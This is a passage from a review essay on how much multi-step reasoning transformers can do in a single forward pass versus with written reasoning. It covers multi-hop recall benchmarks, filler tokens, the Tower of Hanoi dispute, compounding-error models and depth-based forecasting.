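The Gemini scores are less certain because users can't turn off the model's written reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, but he couldn't fully exclude hidden reasoning. Scores also depend on the choice of facts, and Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52% with facts he expected to be better known.

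Another of his tests separates recalling several facts from using one result to find the next. If a question asks for the atomic number of uranium plus Euler's age at death, the model can recall both numbers at the same time and then add them. Harder questions ask for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, so the model can't start the last lookup until it has the sum.

| Model | Sum of two facts | Element whose number is the sum |
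|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.0% | 36.0% |

These models easily name an element from its number, so the extra dependent step probably explains why the second task is so hard. The comparison is imperfect because the harder questions did not use atomic numbers as starting facts.

Models can follow more hops when the facts are in the prompt. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table of every possible answer for each hop, and repeated the problem and the tables, it answered all two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Much of the difficulty is therefore recalling facts from the weights at the right moment.

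### Arithmetic and competition math

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt tested arithmetic with five to seven operations, such as

(77 − (−56)) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × (−68)))

where // means division rounded down. Starting from the innermost bracket, the results are −805, −27, 1,836 and −1,901. The first bracket gives 133, so the answer is 2,034. Five of the six operations have to happen in order, while the network can work out the 133 at any time before the last step.

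Opus 4.5 answered 46% of such problems correctly when it had to answer immediately, and 60% when the prompt repeated the problem ten times. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 53% to 68%. Counting from 1 to 100 as filler helped Opus 4.5 almost as much as repetition. Both methods add token positions where the model can work in parallel, but they don't add serial depth.

*Reading Between the Dots* gives evidence that models use these positions. In DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, replacing the stored keys and values at the filler tokens with those from another question swapped the models' answers. Dots didn't help in the experiment described earlier, but Greenblatt did find measurable gains, only in Claude 3 Opus and later models.

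For math, he had to avoid problems whose answers the model had memorized. On older problems from the American competitions AMC and AIME and from the MATH test set, Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% without written reasoning, and it did as well on hard problems as on easy ones. A model that was working out the answers should do worse on harder problems. He therefore collected 907 problems, mainly from middle-school contests and little-known Hungarian competitions, and accuracy on these did fall with difficulty.

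Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems immediately and 51% with five repetitions. It solved about half of the problems that would take a strong high school student three to four minutes, though Opus 4.5 estimated those times itself.

However, the number of minutes a person needs to solve a problem is a poor measure of its serial depth. One problem in this range is to count the ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, and the next has three, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105. A student may need minutes to find this method, but a model that recognizes the pattern needs only a few multiplications.

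### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Astra model made these questions more pressing. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

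*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* compares Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 on 37 benchmarks without written reasoning. These are some of the scores:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Competition math | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

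Astra made no mistakes on lookups of up to ten hops. This doesn't necessarily mean it took ten steps in a row, because pointer doubling could cover ten hops in four rounds if the prompt lists all the links. Astra did much worse on Sudoku and KenKen, where filling in one cell often depends on filling in others first.

The researchers also estimated Astra's time horizon, which is the time a person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.5's was three minutes. They estimated 2.5 hours for Astra, but the range ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the suite's longest tasks because the suite had too few tasks that Astra couldn't do.

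To get a usable figure, they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The estimate fell to 19 minutes, with a range from eight minutes to an hour. One commenter objected that the upper limit comes from the assumed zeros and that the data support only a horizon of more than about eight minutes. The objection is sound, because with one imaginary benchmark instead of ten, the median estimate rises from 21 minutes to over an hour.

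Questions written to test multi-hop reasoning give a more direct count of hops. For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Rohan Subramani wrote 24 prompts and told Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to answer with their first token. Memorized answers, which he had suspected Astra of using on existing tests, couldn't explain its success here because he had just made up the questions.

Four of the prompts form a series. The simplest asks the model to take the inventor after whom Belgrade's airport is named, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The others replace "Belgrade" with longer and longer descriptions of it:

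| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last capital city down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The last capital city down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birthplace is a well-known fact, but having to recall it first cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%, so the limit seems to depend on the number of hops, not just on how obscure the facts are. Subramani puts Astra's limit at four to five hops and Sol's at two to three. These figures are rough because he asked each question only 20 to 50 times and didn't choose the questions systematically.

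### How far below the ceiling are these models?

OpenAI hasn't published how many layers Astra has. If it runs each token through 96 layers, as GPT-3 does, five hops would average about one per 19 layers. A lookup in the prompt can take as little as one layer. Recalling a fact from the weights may take several, but 96 layers should still have room for more than five such hops.

GPT-4 is better evidence that the depth ceiling isn't the main obstacle. By Pachocki's account, it has at least half of Astra's depth, so if Astra has room for four or five hops, GPT-4 should have room for at least two. Yet GPT-4 answered fewer than 10% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions correctly. Depth alone can't explain this. The remaining explanations are how the models learned and stored the facts, and whether they can retrieve them early enough to use them.

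Looping could help with the last of these because, Subramani suggests, it gives Astra several chances to retrieve a fact from its early layers, which is how small looped networks combined facts that untied ones could not. He says OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence, but he argues that some specific mechanism must let the model use more facts in a row. Greater depth could also explain the improvement, since Astra may be two or three times as deep as its predecessors and manages about twice as many hops. Astra and Sol probably also differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't separate these explanations.

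The tests may also underestimate what models can do. On sums of two facts, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% when the prompt contained the question once and no examples, but 84.7% when it repeated the question five times. Sheffield and colleagues note that a model may not use its full ability when it has to answer without writing out its steps. A test score is therefore closer to a lower limit on the model's ability. Opaque serial depth is an upper limit, and the gap between the two is still wide.

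Even a few unwritten hops can matter in a model that writes out its reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* points out that if each written step covers two hops instead of one, the same amount of text can in principle hold a chain of reasoning twice as long.

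## How well have depth arguments predicted what reasoning models do?

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so a limit on the depth of one forward pass can't rule out long reasoning. The best-known predictions that these models would fail are based instead on the argument that small errors add up until long chains of steps almost never succeed.

### Errors that add up

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem of choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on the problem sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples showed every step of the calculation.

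To find out why, Dziri and colleagues broke each calculation into its parts. For example, 7 × 49 needs 7 × 9 = 63, then 7 × 4 = 28, then 28 plus the carried 6. The partial calculations behind correct answers had appeared in the training data much more often than those behind wrong answers. For one problem size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct answers included at least one wrong step. The researchers concluded that the models were matching familiar pieces of calculations, not applying a general method.

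They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the probability of a wrong answer rises toward one exponentially fast as the number of steps grows. In the simplest case, every step is right with probability *p*, errors are independent and a single error ruins the answer. The probability of getting *n* steps right is then *p*ⁿ:

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps completed half the time |
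|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The last column comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which draws an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a short test, but it makes the longest manageable task ten times as long. The formula therefore supports either forecast, depending on how fast the error rate falls, which it does not predict.

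The assumption that errors are permanent matters even more. Dziri and colleagues' theorem about repeated steps does allow a chance *c* of returning to the right value after a mistake. If *ε* is the chance of a new mistake, the probability *s*ₙ of being right after *n* steps is at most

(1 − *ε* − *c*) *s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*

and in the long run this limit approaches *c*/(*c* + *ε*). They assume that *c* is much smaller than *ε*, because a calculation with a wrong number in it reaches the right result only by luck. A model that rechecks its work doesn't depend on luck. With *ε* = 1% and no recovery, the limit is zero. If checking repairs a mistake with a 20% chance at each later step, the limit is 0.2/0.21, or about 95%, however long the chain is.

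### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never be placed on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on this and three other puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight, and with more disks their accuracy fell to zero. They failed at about the same point even when the prompt contained the algorithm. As the puzzles approached that point, the models also wrote less reasoning, though they were well below their length limit. The researchers suggested that current methods may face fundamental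 barriers. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, argued that the results show even the latest reasoning models can't reason reliably beyond their training distribution.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. One of the other puzzles, River Crossing, has no solution for six or more pairs of people when the boat holds three, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that cannot be solved. In Tower of Hanoi, each move takes about ten tokens, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens can list the moves for 12 or 13 disks at most. Some models stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves, several models solved the puzzle with 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

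Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper, which dropped the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But models had mostly failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before any output limit. Lawsen also accepts that the collapse comes well before the token limit. Removing random sampling from DeepSeek-R1's output didn't prevent the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues rejected the program test because they wanted to know whether a model can carry out the steps, not whether it knows the algorithm. The Decoder reports that a Spanish team repeated key experiments and confirmed much of what Shojaee and colleagues had observed, but disputed their interpretation.

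The models did fail, then, but a sudden collapse is weak evidence that they can't reason. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a constant accuracy of 99% per move produces a steep drop:

| Disks | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 |
| Chance of no errors | 73% | 53% | 28% | 8% | 0.6% |

A constant error rate doesn't fit the results exactly. A first mistake around move 40 suggests an error rate of about 2.5% per move, and at that rate a model would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time.

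Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a formula that fits better. They assume that attention picks up a little noise from irrelevant tokens, that this noise builds up with the length of the task, and that the model makes a mistake once the total passes a threshold. The formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of plausible ways to go wrong. If there are two such ways, accuracy on a task of length *c* is

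1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²))

With *r* = 0.0001, this curve starts flatter than one with a constant error rate and then drops faster:

| Length of task | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated noise | 98% | 63% | 22% | 6% |
| Constant error rate | 80% | 63% | 40% | 16% |

The researchers tested the formula on three reasoning models with about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks included Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied, and multiplication and the number-choosing problem from *Faith and Fate*. The formula fitted well in most cases but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It fitted again when the prompt forced Gemini to add digit by digit, so the model had probably been using different methods for different lengths. Because the researchers fitted the formula's two numbers separately for each model and task, it describes the shape of the decline but doesn't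 predict where the decline will start. A version in which noise builds up more slowly fitted about as well, so the good fit doesn't establish the mechanism.

Newer models still show sudden drops in accuracy. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still did well at the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, while GPT-5 Pro did best on logic formulas. The researchers argue that a model with a real algorithm would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop suggests pattern matching. But a model that follows the right algorithm with a few random errors can also fail abruptly, as the tables show.

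### Correcting errors along the way

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that isn't trained to write long reasoning. In each call, they gave it the strategy and the current position and asked for one move. They repeated the call until one answer led every other by three votes, and discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted.

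If each call is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the probability of completing *s* steps with a lead of *k* votes is

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

If each call is 99% accurate, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of finishing all million moves without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives a 99% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. GPT-4.1-mini was wrong about once in 1,000 calls when its responses were short, so a lead of three was enough.

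Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) studied a puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap places. On a few moves, the reasoning model o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed the mistake. *LEAD* then had the model write out eight moves at a time whenever its votes disagreed, which let it notice when a move caused problems later. This raised the largest puzzle it could solve from 11 checkers per side (143 moves) to 13 (195 moves). Different models had trouble with different moves, so these moves aren't inherently hard.

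In both experiments, the researchers supplied the strategy and built the system that carried the position from one call to the next. The results show that errors need not accumulate, but they don't show that a model will correct its errors without this help.

### Following a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models could carry out a simple plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but without written reasoning, even the best of the small models, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

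The error rate rose during the task, partly because the models' context contained their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the earlier turns, later accuracy fell, even in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. But for Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong.

In another test, the models received many words at once and had to give the total. Large models without written reasoning handled at most six words. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176, with at least 80% accuracy. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

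The six-word limit arose because training hadn't produced a network that looks up all the words and adds their values in one pass. A fixed-depth transformer could in principle do this, since addition doesn't have to be serial, so limited depth doesn't explain the limit.

### What the models of 2026 have settled

Reasoning models now solve research problems that require long chains of argument. OpenAI's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis and the two proofs that VP ≠ VNP, described earlier, are examples from October and November 2026.

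Reasoning models also complete long software tasks. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 37 of the 77 tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need, has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Dziri and colleagues recommended using transformers for tasks with only a few steps. Their theorem is still correct under its assumptions, but their warning was wrong as a forecast for models that write and check their reasoning. The broad conclusion that Communications of the ACM drew from the puzzles was also wrong, since an open problem in mathematics has no solution in the training data to copy.

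The narrower finding of Shojaee and colleagues, that models make mistakes when they write out hundreds of moves in one go, has held up in every later test described here. Those tests also don't contradict Saparov and colleagues' claim that larger transformers won't learn robust search, because that claim concerns what a network learns to do in a few layers. Nor do they contradict the theoretical limits on a single forward pass, and GPT-6 Astra manages only about four or five hops when it can't write anything down.

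Models still do worse on longer tasks, but the causes often have little to do with serial depth. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated scientific investigations, a frontier model solved 8 of 14 that had eight stages, while a scripted program solved 13 of 14. In 29 of its 32 failures on longer investigations, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote fewer notes than its notebook had room for. In the other three, it filled the notebook too late, after the readings it needed had dropped out of its context.

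*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which one event leads to the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step scenes was about a fifth of its score on short ones. The decline was much smaller when the same model ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. The depth of a forward pass can't explain this difference, because it was the same in both cases.

### What has predicted results in controlled studies

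The small-scale experiments in earlier sections have a better record of prediction, though each of the factors they tested has also failed somewhere:

| Factor | Where it predicted the result | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Required depth | Each added layer roughly doubled the number of hops that small transformers could learn; two layers linked vertices up to nine steps apart, and three layers up to 27 | GPT-4 is at least half as deep as GPT-6 Astra but answered fewer than 10% of two-hop questions |
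| Share of training examples within reach | Removing graphs beyond a two-layer network's range made it follow paths instead of counting edges | Deeper networks counted edges even though all their training graphs were within range |
| Intermediate targets or easier examples | Parity, composition and star graphs became learnable | Labels at every position did not let transformers learn long rearrangements without a curriculum |
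| Weight sharing | Looped networks combined stored facts that an untied network of equal depth never combined | An untied network did almost as well on 16-node cycles at its best learning rate, and results for language models conflict |

The evidence is strongest for intermediate targets and easier examples, since both proofs and experiments show their effect on several unrelated tasks. Required depth reliably predicts only failure, because a network with too few layers fails but one with enough layers may also fail. The fitted law relating depth to sequence length has the same weakness, because it used only the best training runs.

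Most of the evidence on the share of examples that a model has enough depth to solve comes from one line of work on graph connectivity. Weight sharing is the least dependable of the four because its benefit varies with the learning rate, initialization and number of loops.

All these studies used tasks whose steps the researchers already knew, so we can't yet use these factors to make a numerical forecast for a typical question to a language model.

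### Should anyone forecast from complexity theory?

The best argument for doing so is that a proven limit holds regardless of how much data or money a developer spends. If the usual conjectures are right, no training method will let a transformer with a fixed number of layers track five objects through sequences of any length in one pass. Complexity theory also pointed to the most important change of recent years. In 2023, before the first reasoning models appeared, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that written steps greatly extend what a transformer can compute. The same theory implies that majority votes add no serial depth, and in the experiments of Sinha and colleagues they brought only marginal gains, while written reasoning took DeepSeek's models from fewer than four steps to over 100. (A running total doesn't strictly need the extra depth, so this agrees with the theory without really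 testing it.)

The best argument against using depth theory to predict what reasoning models do is that it leaves out most of what has changed. Dziri and colleagues point out that transformers can express every task in their tests, so expressibility didn't predict the failures of 2023. In Altabaa and colleagues' comparison of theories, membership in TC0 predicted generalization to longer inputs no better than chance.

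Growth rates show the same problem. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that the serial depth of a forward pass grows by a factor of about 1.8 in three years. Over the same period, a task length that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 35. Longer written reasoning can supply the additional serial steps, as the theory allows, but the theory can't predict how reliably a model will use them.

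The case against depth arguments is stronger for models that can write, check their work and use tools. For these models, measured rates of error and recovery are more useful than a complexity class, though they may not carry over from one task to another. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey from August 2026, concludes that no theory yet predicts how performance declines on longer tasks. Complexity theory is more useful for systems that must answer in a single pass. It can show that a task will eventually become too long for them, but seldom at what length.
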